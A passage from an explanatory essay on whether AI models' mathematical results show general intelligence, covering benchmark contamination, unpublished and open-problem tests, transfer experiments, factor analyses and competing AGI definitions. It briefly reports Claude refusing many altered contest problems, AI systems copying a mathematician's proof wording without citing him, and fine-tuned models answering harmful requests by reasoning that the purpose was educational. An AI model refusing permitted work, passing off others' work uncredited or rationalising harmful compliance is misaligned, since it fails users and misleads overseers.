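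A model that does well on the simple versions and badly on the hard ones may be applying a remembered method without checking that it fits. But the hard versions also require more skill, so a good student's marks would probably fall too. To measure how much of the drop comes from memorising, we would need equally hard problems unlike any in the collection.

*ReverseMath* instead hides one number in a problem, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. Remembering the original answer doesn't help, because the question already includes it.

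Results from 2026 vary widely between models. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) found that three widely used open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, changed their answers on 28.8% to 45.1% of problems after trivial edits that renamed characters or replaced "$5" with "5 dollars". *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American contest for strong school students, in 13 ways. Open-weight models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average, and all of it on some alterations. The leading commercial models mostly kept their accuracy, except that Claude refused to answer many of the altered problems.

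These results do not establish that the weaker models retrieve answers or that the stronger ones reason. A model that fails on scrambled text may have trouble reading it, just as someone who is good at arithmetic may fail an exam printed in an unfamiliar script. A model that could decipher the altered AIME problems might still have recalled the answers, because the alterations did not change the answers and the original problems had been public for at least a year.

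Even a freshly written problem may closely resemble material in a model's training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items that pose the same task as a test question in different words or give away the idea behind it. They found at least one for every problem in one set of programming exercises and for 76% of the problems in a harder set. Developers usually filter test questions out of training data by looking for matching text, but no method that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

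They then trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about the same amount on the unseen half. The gain on unseen questions was still 10 or 11 points when only about four in 10,000 training items were duplicates, the rate they estimated for real training data.

The model had never been given the answers to the unseen half of the questions, so it could not have been retrieving them. It had apparently learned what this kind of question requires, which is much less than learning to reason. Its score on a related test of detective stories stayed flat, but the comparison is weak because that score was close to chance from the start. Some skills therefore fall between a lookup table and a general method, because they work on any new question of a certain type and perhaps nowhere else.

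### Unpublished and unsolved problems

Mathematicians have tried to avoid contaminated tests by using problems whose solutions are not in any training data. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report a stricter successor to the February contest. They collected ten problems that mathematicians had solved in their research but not published, ran four AI systems on them in late May and early June, and had experts grade the proofs without knowing which system wrote them.

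For seven of the problems, at least one system produced a proof that was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this figure combines the best results of all four systems, so it does not mean any of them scored 70%.

The individual solutions are better evidence about retrieval than the total. The second problem resembled one that its author had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his earlier proof. Several submissions followed his wording line by line, even his labels, without citing him. For the fifth problem, one system found a correct proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on the fourth. Referees repeatedly complained that the systems wrote out routine steps in great detail but covered the hardest ones too briefly.

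The systems did best where they had something similar to copy. This gives Ruthenis some support, but adapting a proof to a new setting takes more than retrieval. Mathematicians do it routinely, though they are expected to cite the original. The fifth problem is harder to explain as copying, unless the system had a source that the referees did not recognise.

Unsolved problems have no known answer, published or unpublished. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduced a set of 68 conjectures associated with Paul Erdős, all open the month before. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the ones he thought most difficult and interesting. Models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, so that a computer could check the result. A model cannot score on this set by remembering an answer, as it could on FrontierMath Tier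 4, whose problems have known answers.

Epoch AI gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, without human help and with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts, often with larger budgets. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, put the cost of all the attempts at over $220,000.

One of the three concerned a question from 1931, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. It is about sets of whole numbers in which every selection of members has a different total. The powers of two form such sets, such as {1, 2, 4, 8}. The set {3, 5, 6, 7} also works, and its largest member is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

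As far as anyone knows, Astra could not have looked up this result or the other four. Adamczewski and Bloom also compared the solutions from repeated attempts. On a first look, six disproofs of one conjecture used three distinct arguments, and four proofs of another also used three. We would not expect this variety from a model reproducing a stored proof, though the two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture were essentially the same.

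The low score in the fixed-budget run is not evidence that models are lookup tables either, since people had tried for decades without solving these problems. The score may also understate what the models can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI's release that month.

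It is harder to tell whether the solutions contain new ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom discuss a spectrum described by the mathematician Terence Tao. At one end, a model reproduces a solution from its training data, and towards the other, it recombines known results in ways that can amount to real research. Choosing open problems rules out reproduction but does not show where else on the spectrum a solution falls. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier needed only routine changes to familiar techniques. He chose these 68 hoping they would require more, but he and Adamczewski admit that even a famous problem may be solved by a small adjustment that everyone had missed.

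Ruthenis could accept all of these solutions and still defend his comparison with Cyc. He would have to say that companies have given models mathematical methods and some skill at combining them, rather than a stock of answers. Companies have made special efforts in mathematics, with dedicated teams and collections of worked solutions. His criticism is mainly about fields where nobody has done that work, so tests on mathematical problems, even new ones, can't settle it.

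## Whether skill in one domain goes with skill in others

To judge Ruthenis's criticism, we need to know how skill in mathematics relates to skill in other fields. This involves two questions that people often confuse. The first is whether training in one field improves performance in another, an effect psychologists call transfer. The second is whether high scores in one field predict high scores in another.

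Skill in one domain can predict skill in another even if improving the first would not improve the second. Among schoolchildren, for example, those with bigger feet tend to read better because they are older and have had more lessons, but making a child's feet grow would not improve her reading.

Nesov's claim about training methods doesn't strictly depend on either answer, because the same methods could work in two fields even if training in one did nothing for the other. The five-line argument, however, holds only if success in mathematics predicts wider ability, and transfer is one possible reason it would.

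### Latin, geometry and chess

Nineteenth-century schools taught Latin and geometry partly because educators believed these subjects strengthened the whole mind, as exercise strengthens a muscle. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth tested this belief in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901). They had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then asked them to estimate the areas of larger rectangles and other shapes. People improved much less on these than on the kind of rectangle they had practised with. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice carries over only as far as two tasks share particular elements. On this view, Latin helps with Spanish, because the languages share many word roots, but not with bookkeeping.

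Thorndike returned to the question in *Mental Discipline in High School Studies* (1924), which tested over 8,000 pupils on general thinking twice, a year apart, and compared their gains. The subjects they took made little difference to how much they improved. He suggested that Latin and geometry had gained their reputation for training the mind because able pupils chose them.

Chess has a similar reputation today for improving other skills. The psychologists Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet combined 24 studies in *Do the Benefits of Chess Instruction Transfer to Academic and Cognitive Skills?* (2016). Children who had chess lessons outscored those who had none by about a third of a standard deviation, enough to move an average pupil to about the 63rd percentile. But hardly any of the studies gave the comparison group another new activity, so novelty and attention, rather than chess, may explain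 the gain. In 2019 Sala, Gobet and others reviewed earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including chess, music and video games. After they allowed for placebo effects and journals' preference for positive results, the average effect on skills unlike those trained was about zero.

Chess skill correlates modestly with intelligence. Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues (2016), in *The Relationship Between Cognitive Ability and Chess Skill*, found a correlation of about 0.24 with fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Differences in reasoning therefore account for about 6% of the variation in chess skill (0.24 squared). The correlation was higher among young players (0.32) than among adults (0.11), perhaps because experienced players differ mostly in how much they have practised.

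A test can therefore indicate general ability even if practising for it does not improve that ability. If scores on two tests each correlate at 0.7 with a common ability, and otherwise depend only on skills specific to each test, the two scores will correlate at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on the first test will, on average, score about one above average on the second. But an average candidate who reaches the same score through coaching that improves only skills specific to the first test should still get an average score on the second.

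A language model that has practised on thousands of contest problems may resemble the coached candidate. But broad education does seem to raise scores on intelligence tests. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, estimated the gain at one to five IQ points for each extra year of school. The gain may be because schools teach many of the separate skills the tests require. A language model's initial training on text is also very broad, so experiments with a single game or subject may be a poor guide to its effects.

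### Training models on mathematics

Researchers can study transfer in language models by making identical copies of a model and training each one differently, whereas with children they have to find comparable groups and keep them all motivated.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested over 20 open-weight models that were good at mathematics and found that, for most of them, the gains in mathematics had not transferred to other fields. Because the models differed in many ways, the researchers then trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematical problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it when its own attempts reached the correct answer.

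| Average score of Qwen3-14B-Base | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Tasks needing little reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.7% | 30.2% | 45.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 49.8% | 45.3% | 21.1% |
| After reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 51.0% | 53.2% |

"Other reasoning" covers science, programming, planning and medicine. (The paper gives 60.0% for reinforcement learning in this column, but the four underlying scores average 51.0%.) The last column covers tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the fine-tuned one lost more than half its score on the simpler tasks.

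Most of the gains in other reasoning come from the planning test, on which the original model scored 10.7% and both trained copies scored over 65%. On the remaining tests, which cover science, programming and medicine, fine-tuning on mathematics raised the average only from 36.6% to 37.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 46.2%.

The low starting score also distorts the index that Huan and colleagues use to summarise transfer, which divides the average proportional gain on other tests by the average proportional gain in mathematics. A third copy, which they fine-tuned on solutions without extended reasoning, had by far the highest index for other reasoning, 741.5%, even though it had become worse at programming and medical questions. Its index was high because it had improved little in mathematics and its planning score had risen sharply.

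The fine-tuned copies seem to have learned habits that suited mathematics and used them everywhere. When the researchers asked for a resignation email, the fine-tuned model's word choices differed from the original model's preferences in 158 places, compared with 14 for the model trained by reinforcement learning. Many of the fine-tuned model's differences were words such as "wait" and "alternatively", which suggest second-guessing, a habit useful in a proof but not in a resignation email. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) compares the two methods and similarly reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved other skills better, though gains outside mathematics were limited.

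### Later experiments on transfer

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the weak transfer from fine-tuning, then improved it by training for longer. They trained the same base model on about 20,000 mathematical problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, its mathematics had improved a lot but its other skills had improved little or declined, so stopping there would have suggested that mathematics doesn't transfer. After eight passes, many of the other skills had recovered and passed their starting level. Its score on graduate-level science questions rose from 44.1% to 63.3%, and its score on programming problems from 37.5% to 55.1%.

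Ren and colleagues also trained the model on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Its science score rose to 53.0% and its programming score to 43.8%, although the game teaches no science or programming. The model most likely learned from the worked solutions to try an approach, check it and go back. Thorndike and Woodworth could count this procedure as a shared element. But weaker models trained on the same long mathematical solutions mostly just wrote longer answers, and carelessly written solutions made even the stronger models worse. The training also made models more likely to answer harmful requests, sometimes after reasoning that the purpose was educational.

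The comparison between the two methods may also have been unfair to fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning typically lets a model make several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning typically provides one solution. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on as many attempts as reinforcement learning had used, about 138,000 in all. Fine-tuning then transferred about as well as reinforcement learning, and slightly better when a tenth of the attempts came from a different, stronger model.

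Some of the scores in these studies probably measure something other than reasoning. In the experiments by Hou and colleagues, one fine-tuned model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that usually offers ten options. Guessing would score about 10%, so this model must have failed to give its answers in the expected form. The original model scored 9.2%, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45.7%. Part of that gain may also come from learning to finish an answer properly, which is useful but hardly evidence that mathematics improves knowledge of law or history.

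Transfer also depends on the model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the mathematical problems that Huan and colleagues had collected. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

Their explanation is that reinforcement learning makes strategies that solve the training problems more common and others rarer. Performance on a task in another field then improves if the more common strategies also work there, and declines if the task needs one that has become rare. Consistent with this, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct strategies per question, compared with 3.24 before training. It sometimes used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at the same question, so training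 may have done more than narrow the range of strategies. However, the original model might also have used such a strategy if given more attempts.

This account resembles Thorndike and Woodworth's, and it would explain why transfer is often greater between similar fields. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 percentage points in the fields the training had covered and fell by 3.19 points in the rest. The researchers also trained copies of one small model, each on a single field. Training on either mathematics or programming improved results in the other, but not in law, finance or medicine. Training on those less structured subjects did carry over to mathematics and programming.

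Other studies disagree about which direction of transfer is easiest. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), mathematics was the best of four fields to train on, raising general reasoning by 25.9 points. Training on the database query language SQL made mathematics worse. The experiments in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) suggest that how researchers mark answers can matter more than the subject. Reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. Improving at open-ended tasks required that kind of scoring, because training that only checked for correct answers soon stopped helping. Nesov was therefore right to pay attention to marking, but success at problems with checkable answers is weak evidence about work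 without them.

Surprisingly, practice at chat improved mathematics. Presumably the model had already learned the mathematics from its initial training on text, and further training on either chat or mathematics made it more likely to use what it had learned. Most of these experiments may therefore measure how well practice in one field brings out existing ability in another, rather than whether it creates new ability.

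Transfer between long jobs in different fields would be the most relevant to general competence. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved programming, yet the model's success rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of realistic software problems, rose by 5.8 points. The trained model ran formal tests of its code in nearly twice as many attempts, which suggests that it had learned to check its work. Surge AI, the company behind the study, sells training data and so has an interest in this result. The experiment also didn't isolate the cause of the improvement. Comparing this training with equally extensive training on short office tasks would show whether the length of the jobs mattered.

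### Scores that rise together

Even if training in mathematics did not improve a model's skill in other fields, models that are good at mathematics might still tend to be good in those fields. Researchers have looked for this pattern with factor analysis and related methods, treating each model as Spearman treated each pupil.

Studies that compare language models' scores across many tests usually find one dominant factor. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed public test scores, including those of 1,232 models on one leaderboard, and reported a factor that accounted for 85% of the variation. In *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models and preferred three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability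 + Claudiness* (2025) covered more recent models and again found that the largest component was something like overall capability. The next largest separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest, because they were relatively good at carrying out tasks with tools and relatively weak at mathematics and vision.

A dominant factor does not show that the models share one underlying ability of the kind *g* is sometimes supposed to be in people. If children aged five to fifteen took reading and arithmetic tests, their scores would rise together mostly because older children are better at both. Size has a similar effect among models. Suppose two skills are unrelated among models of the same size, but size accounts for nine-tenths of the variation in each skill across the whole sample. Their correlation will then be 0.9. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori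 Hashimoto found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard test scores. Within each family of models, this component rose steadily with the amount of computation used in training.

Developers' choices also make skills in different fields rise together. A company with more money can buy more mathematical problems, programming exercises and medical text, so its models improve in all three fields even if improvement in one doesn't cause improvement in another. Companies also want to do well on the tests their competitors report, so a factor analysis of those tests may partly measure how much effort each company put into them.

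The correlation is still useful. If all we know about a model is that it is excellent at mathematics, we can infer that it is probably large and recent, and so probably better than most models at programming. We can infer much less if we also know that its developers concentrated on mathematics, just as we learn little from a coached candidate's score. The correlation also covers only the kinds of test analysed. A computer can present and mark nearly all of these, so even if one factor explained 85% of the variation in scores, we could not infer from it whether a model could run a kitchen.

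Tests outside the usual set may not fit the pattern as well. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, compared models' scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles with their ratings on LMArena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. Models with higher puzzle scores did not reliably have higher ratings. The comparison was small, and people's preferences depend partly on style, so the mismatch doesn't show which measure is the worse guide to ability.

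Even when two skills are strongly correlated across models, models can also be much better at one than the other. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) extended METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, called "time horizons", to several fields. In July 2025, the best models had horizons of an hour or more on many reasoning and programming tests, but only about two minutes for operating a computer through its screen. METR thought poor tools might partly explain the short horizon for computer use. If both horizons doubled every four months, they would be perfectly correlated, yet the one for computer use would stay about 30 times shorter, or some 20 months behind. It would have been badly wrong to infer from the correlation that a model with an hour-long horizon in mathematics could also do an hour of office work on a screen.

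METR had to estimate human times for some of the tests, so the exact ratio is uncertain. Its later measurements come mainly from software tasks and don't show how far computer use has caught up.

### What a human test measures in a machine

In psychology, a test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is said to measure. A test can have construct validity for one group but not another. A written history exam measures knowledge of history among fluent readers, but among people who have just started learning the language, it mostly measures reading ability.

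*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why exams might work for people and fail for machines. Nobody can check that a student would correctly classify every possible poem as a haiku or not. But people misunderstand haiku in only a few ways, such as thinking that the middle line has eight syllables, and each misunderstanding produces predictable mistakes. A few well-chosen questions can therefore rule out all of these misunderstandings. If a machine can misunderstand haiku in some way that no person does, it might answer all of those questions correctly and still not know what a haiku is. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

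Some researchers say that a human exam is valid for models if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people. That condition is stricter than necessary, because an exam could work just as well for models with strange misunderstandings, as long as each one led to a wrong answer on at least one question. In principle, examiners could restore a test's validity by studying how models fail and adding questions that expose those failures.

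Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then to use the ones they had defined correctly. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. But they were wrong on about 28% of questions about whether something was an example of the concept, where guessing would be wrong on 50%. (The paper reports this as 0.55, on a scale where 1 is chance.) They also failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and equally often when asked to edit one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

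This measures the problem TsviBT describes with inferring understanding from fluent explanation. The paper gives examples of mistakes that, it argues, no person who understood the concept would make, but its weak point is that it didn't give the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Many people can define iambic pentameter and can't write a line of it. A definition alone may be a poor test of understanding even for people, although also requiring models to classify some examples correctly didn't make the test much better.

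The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current ones. In a separate check, the researchers had models produce an example and later judge whether it was one. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, compared with about 1.5% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, was also consistent, but it failed more than half of the editing tasks.

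Odd mistakes can also lead people to underrate a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that people expect machines to have familiar patterns of strength and weakness, and draw the wrong conclusion when machines don't fit them. A program that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle makes a mistake that no person would make. If intelligence were a single scale, that might be enough to place the program far below us. But optical illusions make people see lines of equal length as unequal, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence.

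Chilson and Schwitzgebel take general intelligence to be the ability to use information to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments. They think there is no correct way to weight these goals and environments to produce one score. A strange mistake shows only that a system has a blind spot, and by the same reasoning, enthusiasts can't rely on a high score. Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests, but those tests predict other abilities, at best, only in humans, and we can't assume that the same correlation holds in a machine.

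The factor analyses need not contradict them. Most language models have similar designs and learn from similar text, so they tend to have similar strengths, and one number summarises many of the differences among them. That number can still be useless for comparing models with people, whose strengths may follow a different pattern.

Their argument is also compatible with learning about a system from its mistakes. One strange error proves little about a system's range, but if the system fails at hundreds of tasks that have nothing obvious in common, its range is narrower than we thought.

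### From mathematics to research

AI research is a useful comparison because it uses mathematics and programming but also requires deciding what is worth trying and when the evidence is good enough. By the summer of 2026, models had proved new theorems that impressed specialists. In July, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same result.

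A model that finds a correct mathematical proof has solved the problem, but an experiment can run perfectly and still fail to answer the research question. We therefore couldn't infer from the agents' success at engineering whether they could do the rest of the research, which includes judging whether an experiment answers the question. A person who could do all the engineering for a NeurIPS paper, by contrast, would probably have picked up some of that judgement along the way.

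Two cases are a small sample, and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way, which may have made them hard to please. We would also need to know how often they would reject the work of a competent human researcher who started from the same question. If they would reject half of it, two human attempts would have a one-in-four chance of both failing.

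## Whether to tighten the definition or drop the term

An AI agent that can do all the engineering for a research paper but can't tell whether its experiment answers the question is general by some standards and not by others. Some people tired of arguing about such cases have proposed defining generality so exactly that anyone can check whether a system has it. Others have proposed that we stop talking about general intelligence and name particular abilities instead.

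### How evenly a system succeeds

In 2021 the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues proposed measuring a system's capability separately from its generality. Capability is how much the system can do, and generality is how evenly it succeeds. A fully general system solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it. An assistant that can do every simple errand and nothing harder has low capability but high generality.

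Let ψ(*h*) be the share of problems of difficulty *h* that a system solves. Its capability, Ψ, is the area under the graph of ψ(*h*). To find its generality, we also need *M*, the area under the graph of *h* × ψ(*h*), which is larger when the successes fall among harder problems. Then

spread = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality = 1 / spread.

Suppose a guild grades locks from 0 to 10 and tests three locksmiths on equal numbers of locks at every level of difficulty:

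| Locksmith | Locks opened | Capability | *M* | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | All up to 5, none harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Ben | Half at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cal | None up to 5, all harder | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

Each of them opens half the locks, so their average scores are the same. But if Ann opens a lock, we know she can open every easier one. We can't infer this about Ben, and it is false of Cal. The five-line argument needed a premise of this kind, that whoever solves hard problems in a domain can also solve problems that are no harder. With this metric, we can check how far the premise holds for a particular system.

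Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tried it on a test in which people and programs continue a series of letters. Two simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They could solve some difficult series of that kind but failed on easy ones that followed a different pattern.

The results depend on how we measure difficulty. A machine that multiplies hundred-digit numbers but misses simple jokes looks very uneven if we call a problem hard when most people fail it. If we instead measure difficulty by the amount of computation required, the multiplication is easy and the machine may look more like Ann. When the researchers compared 419 programs that sort flowers by species, the most general program by one measure of difficulty was not the most general by another.

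The metric also covers only the problems in the test. Ann scores as perfectly general on a test of locks, but we still don't know whether she can wire a plug.

### Levels and percentiles

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, is probably the best-known attempt to replace a single threshold with degrees. It grades systems by depth, which is how well they perform compared with people, and by breadth, which is either narrow or general. It treats autonomy separately.

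An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person. A "competent" one matches the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "virtuoso" one reaches the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) explains that DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo counts as virtuoso narrow AI, while the chatbots of about 2024 reached only "emerging AGI".

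Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, praised the definition as falsifiable and useful in *Import AI 348* (Clark, 2023), and said that every AI policy project begins with the draining job of defining terms. Because the definition has levels, two people who disagree about whether a system is AGI can at least ask which level each of them means.

Nobody can falsify a claim about a system's level without knowing what to test. Scientific American pointed out that Morris and her colleagues had not specified which tasks to use, how many a system must master to be general, or how to establish the human level for comparison. Morris replied that finding the right tasks was still an active area of research.

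Whether a system counts as general can depend on how the list of tasks is divided. Suppose "general" means competent at more than half the tasks on a list, and the list is writing, programming, managing a team and settling a quarrel. A system that can do only the first two is not general. If the author of the list divides writing into letters, reports and speeches, the same system can do four tasks out of six and counts as general.

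The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Somebody who knows fifty words of Welsh is far above the world median but near the bottom among Welsh speakers. Morris and her colleagues compare a competent system with skilled adults, which is a demanding standard if "skilled adults" means people who practise the skill in question. Dropping the word "skilled" would make the standard much easier to meet for any task that few people have learned.

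Even specialists can lose track of which level applies. Morris and her colleagues placed the leading chatbots at emerging AGI, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that their framework placed current systems at competent narrow AI and not at any level of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with making it harder to shift a single threshold. It objects that there is no fixed procedure for revising the levels or the choice of benchmarks, and that both remain tied to Google DeepMind, which wrote them. It would be better for an independent body to maintain them, since Google DeepMind also builds systems that people will want to grade.

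### Ten components at ten per cent each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) does supply a list of tasks. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. The list is based on Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from about a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. It has ten components, each weighted 10%, and a total of 100% counts as AGI.

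| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about novel problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
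| Total | 27% | 57% |

The mathematics component runs from arithmetic to calculus. GPT-5 already had full marks on it, so none of the theorems that models proved in 2026 could have raised that score. Hendrycks and colleagues had decided in advance that mathematics, however advanced, could supply at most a tenth of general intelligence. They may be right, but a defender of the argument from mathematics would say that the dispute is about how much mathematics should count.

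Other weights would give very different totals from the same test results. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven components shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If storing new memories counted for 40% and the other nine shared the rest equally, it would score 38%.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% and still be unable to store any new memories, which would severely limit it. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Reynolds (2025) similarly objected in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a very fast system earns nine points for speed even if it retains nothing between sessions.

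A different way of combining the scores can stop strengths from making up for weaknesses. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the whole result zero. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averaged the results of a range of methods, from the ordinary mean to ones that give low scores even more weight than the geometric mean does. GPT-5's score fell to 24% and GPT-4's to 7%.

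That approach also involves an arbitrary choice. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's geometric mean is about 15% if the zero becomes a millionth of full marks, and about 39% if it becomes a hundredth. No memory test is precise enough to determine which value to use. Fourati also notes that 24% is closer than the ordinary mean to GPT-5's results on another puzzle test, but two tests with different scales can give similar percentages by coincidence.

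Some people don't fit the rule that a serious weakness rules out general intelligence. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, would have scored close to zero on two of the ten components, and she graduated from college and wrote a dozen books. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that they were describing a target for machines, not a test for people. In that case, though, a score below 100% shows only that a machine can't do everything on the list, not that it lacks the kind of intelligence people have.

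*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, proposes an approach that does not add scores into a total. It also uses ten faculties, but it leaves out mathematics and includes attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking). Evaluators would give the same tests to a system and to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, then plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty.

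A profile is an improvement on a total score because it shows weaknesses that the total would hide. But the approach is still mostly a plan. Burnell and colleagues plotted profiles only for imaginary systems, and they say that good tests are lacking for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They also accept that nobody has yet established how much a weakness in each faculty affects performance on real tasks.

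Tight definitions keep the meaning of "AGI" from shifting within a single argument. For example, "GPT-5 scored 57% by Hendrycks and colleagues' method" has a definite meaning. But once several groups have published precise definitions of AGI, somebody can meet one and announce the result to readers who have another in mind. To avoid this, people would have to name the definition every time, and the word "AGI" would then add very little.

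### The case for dropping the term

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that better definitions won't be enough. They describe six traps that talking about AGI makes worse. The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word think they share a goal. Others include presenting a choice of values as a technical matter, adopting goals because of luck or money, and excluding the people the technology will affect.

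The trap closest to the argument from mathematics is "generality debt". Programmers speak of technical debt when a shortcut saves time now but creates more work later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think developers likewise use a system's generality to put off deciding what it is for. A hospital that buys a general assistant, for example, may not have decided whether it will draft letters, answer patients' questions or suggest diagnoses. Each use needs its own test, and the hospital still has to do that work after buying the product.

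"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including success at many tasks, success at unfamiliar tasks, the ability to handle many kinds of data, and performance that people find surprising. It recommends that researchers specify which of these they are pursuing and why, pursue many specific goals at once, and include more people in choosing those goals.

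They take seriously the reply that AGI could be defined more carefully, and credit the "Levels of AGI" framework with exposing some of the disagreements that the term hides. But they note that people often adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with pursuing many goals. They also think "intelligence" and "generality" have such strong associations that a careful definition in a paper will not control how the public understands these words.

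This second point is stronger, and the olympiad results support it. OpenAI described a tool with many uses and, in the next sentence, progress towards general intelligence. A footnote with a definition would probably not have kept readers from connecting the two. But the claim that talk of AGI makes science worse is causal, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues mostly support it with examples. Researchers chased high scores on image-recognition tests for years without mentioning AGI. We would need to compare similar projects that do and don't use the term to know how much harm it does.

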